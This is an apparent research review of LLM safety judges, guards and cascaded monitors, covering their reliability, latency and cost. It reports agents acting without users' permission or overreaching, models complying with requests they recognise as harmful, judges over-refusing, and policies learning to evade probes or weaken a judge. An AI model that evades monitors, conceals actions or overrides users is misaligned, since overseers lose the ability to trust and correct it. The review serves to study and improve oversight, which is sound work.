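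Between 18% and 43% of the flips occurred on clear cases after a rewrite that preserved the meaning. Weng and colleagues treat this range as an upper bound on the share caused by unreliable judging, because some of the rewrites moved an exception, which may have made it more prominent. Without those rewrites, the range is 15% to 34%.

If flips were spread evenly across the cases sampled from this benchmark, 30% would be on clear cases with rewrites that preserved the meaning. This is because half of the cases were clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite preserved the meaning, while the other two deliberately changed the emphasis. The observed shares therefore suggest that flips are not strongly concentrated on ambiguous cases, but they don't show that wording caused the flips. The clear cases alone give better evidence of a wording effect, because equivalent rewrites changed 2.7% to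 6.5% of the four smaller judges' verdicts on them beyond rerun noise.

Weng and colleagues also tested a larger frontier judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than on a rerun. They still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases, but those changes look like ordinary variation between reruns. A more capable judge may therefore be much less sensitive to wording, though this result comes from only one model.

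The most stable judge under one set of rules may not be the most stable under another. Of the four smaller judges in the main test, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by wording, but it was the most affected when Weng and colleagues used a second set of rules. Developers therefore need to test a judge with the rules they intend to use.

### Judges that keep to their own idea of safety

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested how well 13 judges adapt to new rules, mostly by having them decide whether users' requests were safe. The judges were about as accurate when given no definition of safety as when given the researchers' standard one. A judge may therefore score highly on an ordinary benchmark only because the developer's rules resemble what it learned in training.

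Alloula and colleagues then changed the definition of unsafe. One version made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a question about where to get help. On a set of French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese requests, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

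When the rules made only ball sports unsafe, most judges classified every item correctly, so the judges did not simply fail to understand instructions. But the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misclassified 15% to 45% of requests that were harmful in the ordinary sense but safe under these rules.

Alloula and colleagues also removed all mention of safety, keeping the same definitions but asking the judges to sort requests into "class 1" and "class 2". The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to a new definition, although still fewer than they should have. The words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to make judges apply a boundary they learned in training. Neutral labels might therefore help developers with unusual rules, though Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable judge may also be easier to mislead.

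These results seem to conflict with the test by Weng and colleagues, in which lenient rules had a large effect. The difference may arise because they deliberately included many cases that people label differently under strict and lenient rules. A judge may follow the rules in such cases but rely on its training when the rules contradict a firmly learned boundary.

Judges made more use of new facts than of new definitions. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 requests containing slang or references that appeared after July 2024. Explaining these terms to the judges raised their average F1 score by 0.06, where F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Irrelevant explanations had little effect.

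### Violence is easier to judge than financial advice

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six general-purpose judges on two kinds of request. The first involves violence, self-harm, crime and similar dangers. The second is for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, such as whether to hire them.

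Pairs of judges agreed 74% of the time on whether English answers about regulated matters were safe. A chance-corrected measure similar to kappa was −0.04, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. Judges that call nearly everything safe will usually agree, even if they never flag the same answer as unsafe. On violence and similar dangers, the judges agreed 92% of the time and the corrected measure was 0.60. It ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 across six languages.

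Much of the disagreement about regulated advice came from the judges applying different standards for what is unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the other judges rated most of them safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, and they asked the judges whether a response was safe without specifying whether giving such advice was itself unsafe, so it is not clear which judges were wrong.

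### Can a panel of judges do better?

Like an ensemble of reward models, a panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this is true for nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people. If there are $k$ judges and the average correlation between their errors is $\bar\phi$, the number of effectively independent votes is

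$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

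Applying this to safety is an inference, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a similar pattern among safety judges. On some kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. On a balanced set of answers that the other three judges had all misjudged, the remaining judge's accuracy was as low as 17%. If the errors had been independent, the other judges' failures would not have affected its accuracy.

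Errors caused by wording seem to overlap less. When Weng and colleagues reworded the rules, different judges changed their verdicts on mostly different cases. A mixed panel might therefore reduce sensitivity to wording but do little about the blind spots its members share.

#### A panel in use

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, forms panels by running a single judge repeatedly. Each of its 21 evaluators checks its products' output for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or praising work too much. The evaluators run after the answers have gone out, and staff review what they flag. A separate system moderates conversations in real time.

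*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators produced about 140,000 flags in six months, and that a second judge disagreed with 94% of them. On another occasion, a supplier upgraded one judge model, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not become less accurate.

The company made three changes. First, an evaluator now flags an item only if every run of its judge finds a failure. The judge runs up to five times per item but stops as soon as one run finds no failure, so most items need only one run. Second, the company chose the best judge model for each evaluator. Third, it relaxed the written criteria so that only clear and serious failures count. For example, three phrases of praise used to be enough to mark an answer as sycophantic. Now the answer must contain at least five,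 and they must displace the teaching.

Rohlfs and colleagues compared the old and new evaluators on 2,482 artificial test cases. Flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, raising the share of flags that were correct from 0.6% to 49%. However, the team used the same cases to choose the new settings, and checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand.

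To check that the softer criteria still caught severe failures, the team wrote or generated 570 obvious examples, and the new evaluators caught all of them. The team rejected one proposed set of criteria because it passed an answer that ignored a student's distress. But the 570 failures were all synthetic and included no borderline cases, so the result doesn't show how many real failures the evaluators miss. Some evaluators had only 12 test cases, and a perfect score on 12 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

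The panels probably contributed less than the new criteria. For three of the evaluators, the team tested panels before changing anything else, and requiring three unanimous runs instead of one cut flags by only about 40%. Five evaluators ended up using a single run, so panels played no part in their improvement. One of these five went from flagging 11.3% of cases to none.

### Random error, systematic bias and ambiguous rules

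Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps only with random error, where the judge gives different verdicts on the same item. If each run has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three runs is wrong 2.8% of the time and the majority of five 0.9%. This works only for items that the judge usually gets right. If it is wrong on an item in 60% of runs, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

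The voting rule also changes the error rates. Suppose the chance of error is again 10% per run, for both harmful and harmless items. Requiring three unanimous votes to flag an item cuts false alarms from 10% to 0.1% but raises misses from 10% to 27%. MagicSchool could accept more misses because its evaluators do not block anything, and Rohlfs and colleagues say the unanimous rule would be wrong for front-line moderation. If a filter instead blocks an item when any of three runs flags it, misses fall to 0.1% but false alarms rise to 27%.

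Systematic bias is an error that recurs whenever the judge sees the same kind of item. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared the judge's labels with people's and found that WildGuard classified many refusals as compliance but few compliant answers as refusals. Running the judge again mostly repeats such errors. If MagicSchool's false flags had been purely random and affected 1% of items in each run, requiring three runs to agree would have left only one harmless item in a million flagged. In fact, about 60% of flags came back on all three runs.

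Agreement between runs is weak evidence that a judge's verdict is right. In one case that Weng and colleagues describe, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, yet the judge called its behaviour unsafe under the original rules and in all three reruns. It changed its verdict only when the exceptions were moved to the front. Varying the prompt can reveal instability that doesn't show up in reruns. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a small judge gave the same verdict under three different prompts for only 75% of about 2.5 million outputs. But developers need human labels to find a bias that persists across prompts. Once they know about it, they can change the judge, its instructions or the threshold.

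Ambiguity in the rules is a different problem, because there may be no correct verdict. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that even a clear definition of harmful content can leave a large grey area over how much harm is enough. A split vote across repeated runs may reveal such a case, but a judge can also give the same verdict every time on a question the rules leave open, as Claude Haiku 4.5 may have done with regulated advice. Developers can look for ambiguity by having several people apply the rules independently. If informed people still disagree after discussing a case, the developers need to decide what they want, rewrite the rules, and test whether the judge follows the new version.

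## What does a slow judge add at runtime, and what does it cost?

A reasoning judge can take most of a second, or longer, to assess one item. How much that delay matters depends on what has to wait for the verdict.

### Where the delay falls

A filter that checks a request before the policy starts on it has very little time, because the user is waiting for the first word. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) puts the typical limit at under 50 milliseconds and estimates that guards that generate their verdict as text take 200 to 600. Small models that return a score in a single pass take roughly 35 to 50. A probe can't run this early, because it needs activations that exist only once the policy has read the prompt. A service can hide some of a slow judge's delay by running the policy and the judge at the same time and holding back the answer until the verdict arrives, but it then wastes some computing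 on every request it blocks.

Most chatbots stream their answers, so users see each word as the policy writes it, and a filter has to keep up. If the policy writes 50 tokens a second and a judge takes 0.8 seconds, the user receives another 40 tokens before the verdict arrives. A judge that reread the growing answer every 40 tokens would also assess a 1,000-token answer 25 times. Probes and fast classifiers are much better suited to filtering streamed text.

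The service could instead hold back the whole answer and check it once. At the same speed, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds to write, so the user would see the first word after 10.8 seconds. Nearly all of that wait comes from giving up streaming, so a faster judge would hardly shorten it. A slow judge therefore makes the most sense here when nobody is watching the answer appear, such as when a system writes reports overnight.

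An AI agent, which carries out a task by issuing commands to other software, may work for minutes or hours, and checking 50 of its actions at 0.8 seconds each adds 40 seconds. The reason to wait is also stronger, because nobody can take back an email or a payment once the agent has sent it.

Some rules for agents can be enforced without a judge. Ray describes an assistant that may not send any one recipient more than a fixed amount per day, and a simple counter can enforce that limit. The assistant also may not email personal information to unapproved recipients, and recognising personal information takes judgement. Checking each action before it happens cannot enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes the payment, it has not yet broken the rule, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm it.

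A check after the fact delays nobody, so a judge can take as long as the developer is willing to pay for. It can't prevent the first harm, but it can lead the developer to close an account or improve another filter. Anthropic runs checks both during conversations and after the fact. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several classifiers that run at once during the conversation and can change how Claude responds to a prompt as well as inform enforcement decisions. A safeguards plan that Anthropic published in May 2025 lists offline monitoring separately.

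### Does writing out the reasoning improve accuracy?

*RealGuard* has the most detailed comparison of speed and accuracy, and tested guards on fixed sets of labelled requests and answers. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before its verdict, while ThinkGuard gives its verdict first and can explain it afterwards. The RealGuard model started as a copy of GuardReasoner and was then trained to work without the written reasoning. The last column averages F1 scores for judging requests, judging answers and recognising refusals.

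| Guard | Method | Time per item | F1 on requests | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Verdict only | 29 ms | 68.80 | – |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Verdict only | 54 ms | 83.71 | 84.52 |
| ThinkGuard 8B | Verdict, then optional explanation | 38 ms | 78.81 | 78.55 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Written reasoning, then verdict | 792 ms | 80.98 | 83.95 |
| RealGuard 8B | Hidden reasoning, then verdict | 57 ms | 82.82 | 84.91 |

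The times differ mainly because of how much each guard writes. GuardReasoner generated about 285 tokens per item, and RealGuard about 15.

Qwen3Guard beat GuardReasoner without any written reasoning, but its scores depend on how the tester interprets its labels. The table uses the looser of two interpretations. The stricter one lowers Qwen3Guard's F1 on requests to 76.55 and raises its F1 on answers from 78.77 to 81.10. So the choice of interpretation can matter more than whether the guard reasons. The guards also differ in their underlying models and training data, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about reasoning than Na's controlled comparison, which found no gain from it.

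Reasoning does seem to help a general model that was not trained as a guard. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) report in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* that GPT-4o's average F1 on five sets of requests was 74.2 without written reasoning and 80.6 with it. But a version of GuardReasoner with only 1 billion parameters scored 83.1. Its training data came from some of the same sources as the tests, so it had already learned roughly the standard those tests use. Reasoning may help a judge apply a standard it has not learned, and add little once training has taught it the standard. This explanation fits all these results, but nobody has tested it directly.

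Comparisons across papers need care. GuardReasoner's 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 84.4 on requests when every test set counts equally, but about 81 when the sets are weighted by size. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that there is no common standard for evaluating guards.

### Moving the reasoning into hidden states

Several teams have tried to keep the benefit of reasoning without the time it takes to write it out. A language model normally uses the activations of its last layer, called a hidden state, to choose a token, which becomes its next input. A model that reasons in hidden states uses the hidden state itself as the next input, so it can do several steps of computation without writing anything.

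CoLaGuard, the guard that Sai and colleagues built, learns to do this in stages. It first trains on examples that contain written reasoning followed by a verdict. Each later stage replaces one more step of the reasoning with hidden states. If the written steps are $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and the hidden states are $z_1, z_2, \dots$, then at stage $k$ the training example changes as follows:

$$(r_1, \dots, r_m)\ \rightarrow\ (z_1, \dots, z_k,\ r_{k+1}, \dots, r_m)$$

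The training loss covers only the remaining text and the verdict, so the hidden states have no target of their own and are trained only to help predict these. CoLaGuard uses six hidden steps because about 80% of the training examples had six or fewer written steps. A final stage removes any text left over from longer examples.

One difficulty is that the model learned to take tokens as input, and hidden states look different from the lists of numbers that represent tokens. Sai and colleagues therefore feed in a mixture:

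$$\alpha\, h + (1-\alpha) \sum_{v} p(v)\, e(v)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $p(v)$ is the probability the model gives to $v$ as the next token, and $e(v)$ is the vector that represents $v$. The sum is an average over the tokens the model might have written. During training, $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.6.

CoLaGuard matched GuardReasoner's average F1 while running 12.9 times as fast and using 22.4 times fewer tokens. RealGuard uses a similar method but determines when to stop, and its 8-billion-parameter version needed only 1.6 hidden steps on average. With so few steps, it is close to an ordinary fast classifier. Its accuracy may come more from training on written reasoning than from any reasoning at runtime, and the extra training on top of GuardReasoner may explain part of its lead.

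Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, avoid the sequence of hidden steps altogether. Their teacher is a guard that writes the best case for a request being harmless, then the best case for it being harmful, and then weighs the two. The student, LR-Guard, adds 32 special tokens to the end of the request, with 8 for each case and 16 for the weighing, and processes them all in one pass. Training pulls the student's internal summary $z_i$ of each part towards the teacher's summary $h_i$ by minimising

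$$\sum_{i} \big[1 - \cos(h_i, z_i)\big]$$

which is zero when the summaries point in the same direction. If the teacher gave the wrong verdict on an example, the student ignores the teacher's weighing and verdict and learns only weakly from the two cases.

LR-Guard was 19.4 times as fast as its teacher on single requests and 10.9 times as fast on batches of 50. Islam and colleagues trained both guards on three datasets and tested each version on all three. LR-Guard's F1 was within 1.5 points of the teacher's in all nine comparisons, and higher in six. The training data affected F1 much more than the choice of guard did. On one test set, LR-Guard scored 88.9 after training on data from the same source and 73.8 after training on data from another.

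#### Do these guards keep a reasoning judge's resistance?

All these tests are static, so the requests and answers did not change in response to the guard. RealGuard's tests included about 3,100 adversarial examples. The 3-billion-parameter version did as well as GuardReasoner on these, but nobody had written them to defeat RealGuard in particular.

Equal scores on a fixed test are a poor guide to how judges behave under optimisation, as Liu and colleagues found with reasoning and non-reasoning judges. A guard with hidden reasoning might behave like either kind. Its one possible advantage is that a policy has less scope to make it check less carefully, which is what happened to the judge in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment. To settle the question, researchers would have to train a policy against each of the original guard and its faster copy, or pay people to attack both.

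### What a larger judge can take into account

A filter's value depends on the kind of violations it screens. Ray found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of the violations in a curated set but only 54% of injected instructions in agent tasks. An injected instruction is text placed in a web page, file or email to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. The guard was worse at telling these instructions from permitted behaviour. A stricter threshold doesn't explain the difference, because false-alarm rates were similar, at 9% to 10%.

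False alarms at this rate would also make an agent hard to use. If a filter wrongly blocks 10% of permitted actions and errors are independent, a harmless task with 20 actions has an 88% chance of at least one wrong block.

Injected instructions are probably hard for such guards because the resulting action can look ordinary. Sending an invoice to a new address is fine if the user asked for it, but it is theft if the instruction came from a web page. A judge has to know what the user wanted and where the instruction came from, which may mean reading a long record of the agent's work.

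In *Models watching models*, Olickel (2026) ran about 220,000 real agent commands through Jev, the fast commercial model that Lee and colleagues used as a reward. Jev flagged 3,814 commands (1.73%) at a threshold of 0.5. The problems Olickel reviewed included deleting files that did not belong to the agent, exposing passwords or keys, and going beyond the assigned task. Another 3,014 commands scored between 0.45 and 0.5, so lowering the threshold to 0.45 would have raised the number of flags by 79%. Olickel considers Jev useful for sorting commands but would not trust it to secure an agent.

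Some harm is visible only across many conversations. A click farm, which generates fake activity on websites, may send thousands of requests that each look harmless. A classifier that scores one exchange at a time would miss it, however accurate the classifier was. To detect such patterns, Anthropic has a model summarise individual interactions and then summarise the summaries. Anthropic gives the model a list of known harms but also instructs it to flag overtly harmful use that the list doesn't describe.

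General models may also recognise a wider range of attacks. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that asking a general model whether a request was harmful worked much better than using specialised products. Some of those products caught almost no harmful questions that were asked directly or encoded in base64, a standard way of representing data as text. The products tested were probably weaker than the best guards now available, so the gap may have narrowed.

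#### Applying new rules

Slow judges such as OpenAI's open ones accept new rules at runtime, but so do Jev and Laya, which both take written criteria as input. Laya is a model with 322 million parameters that Chen adapted for use as a filter.

Taking the criteria as input doesn't ensure that a model applies them well. Before any special training, Laya wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate legal questions, such as whether posting certain slogans abroad would be a crime. Training on similar questions cut this to one but lowered Laya's accuracy on a general safety test from 60.3% to 56.8%, and Chen had to mix general examples back into the training to recover it. A slow judge might not have needed retraining to tell asking about a law from breaking it, though Chen didn't test one. But Alloula and colleagues found that LLM judges given unfamiliar rules often keep to the idea of safety they learned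 in training.

*CourtGuard* (2026) tries to adapt to new rules by having language models argue about how dangerous an answer is. Its prompts tell the models that they are analysing content, not creating it, and that refusing would prevent an important evaluation. This suggests that general models sometimes refuse to judge dangerous text. A service that uses a general model as a runtime filter has to decide in advance whether to block or pass an item when the model gives no verdict.

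#### Giving reasons

Written reasons help a human reviewer see what a judge flagged, but the user doesn't have to wait for them. ThinkGuard reaches a verdict in 38 milliseconds, then takes another 1.5 seconds to explain it. RealGuard takes about 245 milliseconds more to add its explanation, and LR-Guard can reproduce its teacher's style of argument on request.

Such an explanation can direct a reviewer to the relevant passage to check, but reviewers shouldn't treat it as a record of how the guard decided. LR-Guard writes its explanation after the verdict, and training rewards explanations that resemble what the teacher would have written. Islam and colleagues point out that even reasoning written before a verdict may not reflect how the model reached it.

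### Letting the model assess its own conversations

Checking every conversation with a capable judge takes a lot of compute, largely because the judge has to reread the whole conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic avoids this rereading. After Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

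The method adds little computation because a language model keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. Claude therefore only has to process the new instruction and write a few tokens. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, puts the extra computing at under 2%. Other methods also need much less computation than they used to, and Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction for their classifiers.

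On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-alarm rate. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which can be wrong. If that classifier catches 80% of real violations and self-assessment catches 78% of those, self-assessment's true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%, depending on how many of the remaining violations it catches. Any violation that only self-assessment flagged would count as a false alarm.

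Models often answer requests that they can identify as harmful. In the tests in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, Claude 3.7 did so up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time. A model that is asked separately afterwards can therefore still report a conversation in which it has just cooperated.

Larger models also make better assessments. According to 凤凰网, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. Claude learned the task from a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had been given the full safety rules. When the researchers left all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training data, recall on the missing category hardly fell. This suggests that the model applies a general understanding of harm, at least for categories covered in its other training.

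#### Why Anthropic uses it after the fact

Self-assessment was much less useful for blocking attacks in real time. 凤凰网 reports that attackers still succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 79% without it. Attackers can see which message was blocked, then rephrase it and try again, whereas a silent check afterwards gives them no feedback.

False alarms are another reason. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful by the stronger classifier's standard, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and about 9,990 wrong ones, so only about 7% of the resulting blocks would be right.

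Anthropic instead groups the flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety team. A simple calculation, which assumes independent errors, shows why grouping helps. An account with 100 harmless conversations a day would collect one wrong flag on average, and ten or more on fewer than one day in a million. If 20 of those conversations were harmful, it would collect at least ten flags on more than 99% of days. But errors may not be independent, since a law firm that asks about crimes all day might collect wrong flags every day. This is one reason to have people review the accounts.

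Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from one customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Such cases show that self-assessment finds real harm, but they don't measure how much it misses.

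Because Claude learned from another model's judgements, it probably shares that model's blind spots. Self-assessment is also better suited to catching misuse by people than misbehaviour by the model. Self-assessment has flagged agents that acted without their users' permission, but a model that concealed such an action in its answer could conceal it in the assessment too.

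## How are fast and slow filters combined, and how does optimisation pressure change the choice?

Anthropic and OpenAI both use cascades to limit the cost and delay of a slow filter, but their cascades differ in what the fast stage screens for and whether the slow stage writes out its reasoning.

### What a cascade costs

If the fast stage costs $c_1$ per item, the slow stage costs $c_2$, and the fast stage escalates a share $e$ of items, the average cost per item is

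$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Suppose the fast stage uses a third as much compute per item as the slow stage and escalates 10% of items. If the slow stage uses 1 unit per item, the combined filter averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, less than half the compute needed to run the slow stage on everything. The fast stage accounts for 77% of this total because it checks every item. Halving its compute per item would therefore reduce the total by 38%, while halving the slow stage's would reduce it by 12%.

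These proportions come from an earlier cascade by Cunningham and colleagues, who later replaced its fast stage with a probe. They estimate that a probe on a policy with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, so $c_1$ is practically zero. The probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, which lowers the total to 0.055. This is an eighth of the earlier cascade's compute, which matches the reduction they report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute for the whole filter at roughly 1%.

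Anthropic points out that a cascade also lets the fast stage flag far more than a filter that blocks directly, because a false alarm leads to a closer check instead of a refusal. In the trial on real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests, so the closer check cleared about 99% of what the probe had escalated.

### A probe followed by a classifier

In the latest system from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe scores every exchange while the policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is writing its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores:

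$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Here $z$ is the score before the logistic function turns it into a probability. If the probe gives a 90% chance of harm ($z = 2.20$) and the classifier gives 20% ($z = -1.39$), the combined score is 0.58, or 64%. A low classifier score therefore can't easily clear an exchange when the probe gives a high probability of harm.

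Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier ones. Cost is relative to the oldest system, and "serious vulnerability" has the same meaning as before.

| System | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 |
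| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The cost fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third rows, but a newer model and a more efficient implementation account for a factor of 3. The cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

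Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% refusal rate it published for its original system. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that type of system, it refused only 0.073% of requests, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The latest system also refuses slightly more requests than the cascade before it.

The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the latest system were as weak as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the previous cascade's rate, they would yield 1.7 on average, so finding one is hardly evidence of an improvement. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, although attackers learn from one another.

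The tests also differed in ways that could favour either side. The systems did not all guard the same policy. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced half the questions, raised the top reward and gave attackers sample questions with marking criteria. Outside experts also found more general attacks on the earlier cascade that the paid attackers missed.

#### Why the probe and classifier work well together

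A test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges gives better evidence for combining a probe with a classifier. Cunningham and colleagues used only exchanges from attackers whose work was not used to train the classifiers, and set every filter to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. The probe alone let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, almost matching the Haiku 4.5 classifier. Combining the probe with that classifier beat either one alone, as well as a combination of two separate classifiers that needs more compute. The researchers chose the combination's weights on the same test data, but equal weights did nearly as well.

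The probe and the classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two separate classifiers did, which suggests that their errors overlap less. If two scores have the same error variance and their errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging the scores leaves $(1+\rho)/2$ of that variance. This is 90% at a correlation of 0.8 and 70% at 0.4.

One likely reason for the smaller overlap is that the probe reads what the policy has computed about the text, whereas the classifier has to interpret the text itself. Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate the policy's activations than its output. Training may remove that advantage, since some policies trained against fixed probes have learned to evade them while still complying with harmful requests. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, but a second check can correct these errors.

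Screening an answer while the policy writes it requires a special loss. Suppose two conversations begin identically but only one turns harmful. Each label covers a whole conversation, so ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the loss at token $t$ the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s}}$$

where $z_t$ is the probe's smoothed score at that token. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless hardly count, so it can rate the beginning as harmless and react only when the harm appears. A confident flag anywhere in a harmless conversation still produces a large loss. In tests, removing both this weighting and the smoothing gave the weakest probe.

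#### Why not a reasoning judge?

The classifier in this cascade writes no reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues do not explain why, but their design suggests two likely reasons. First, the classifier scores an answer in batches of tokens and can stop it midway, whereas a reasoning judge would have to write a new assessment for each batch. Second, the classifier returns a graded score, which the system can combine with the probe's and compare with a threshold set to keep refusals rare. As noted earlier, a reasoning guard's scores can cluster so tightly around 0 and 1 that changing the threshold has little effect.

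Nobody has reported a version of this system with a reasoning judge in the same position, so the system shows that this choice works in practice but not whether it is the best one.

### Cascades that end with a reasoning judge

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI used a fast classifier that only determined whether a text was about biology. If it was, a reasoning judge decided which category of biological threat it belonged to, if any, and whether the user could see it. The system checked users' messages, the policy's calls to external tools and the final answer.

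The fast classifier checks whether a text is about biology, which is simpler than judging whether it is dangerous. An ordinary homework question about cells should trigger it, and the judge should then let the answer through. The amount of computation the judge uses therefore depends on how often people ask about biology, however rare dangerous requests are.

The fast classifier had a recall of 96.0%. The judge had a recall of 83.8% on a deliberately difficult set that included attacks an earlier version had missed. Multiplying the two gives a combined recall of about 80%, but this is a rough estimate because OpenAI measured them on different test sets. OpenAI favoured recall over precision, and about a third of the judge's flags on the difficult set were wrong.

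OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a more elaborate version that also covers cybersecurity. The two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family have classifiers that read their activations. In high-risk uses, the answer pauses when a suspicious pattern is detected, and a separate check determines whether to block it. The fast stage escalates a text if any one of its classifiers flags it, which raises recall but also increases the number of escalations. The slow stage is a reasoning judge similar to the open ones OpenAI released in 2025.

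On difficult examples, the whole cascade caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. For cybersecurity, checking the request caught 74.9% and checking the answer caught 79.8%. If the two checks made independent errors on the same cases, together they would catch about 95%. The actual figure of 80.6% suggests that a case missed by one check usually gets past the other.

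#### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a cascade that decides which actions may go ahead without the user's approval. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions such as reading files and editing them inside the project. For anything else, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides in a single token whether to block, and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reads the same input again and reasons before deciding. Only the final instruction differs, so the system can reuse nearly all of its earlier computation.

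| Filter | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast stage, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the fast stage had flagged, but also about 11% of the overreaching actions and 4% of the data leaks. Slow reasoning therefore made this cascade less disruptive but also less strict. The 17% is very uncertain because it represents only nine actions, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

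In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. More reasoning doesn't necessarily fix this kind of error, because it also gives the judge more chances to justify the action wrongly.

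Anthropic has since strengthened the filter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. A filter with a sizeable miss rate can therefore be safer than asking people who are used to clicking "approve".

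### What the fast stage never escalates

A slow judge can't catch an item that it never receives. If $R_1$ is the fast stage's recall and $R_2$ is the slow stage's recall on the harmful items that reach it, the cascade's recall is

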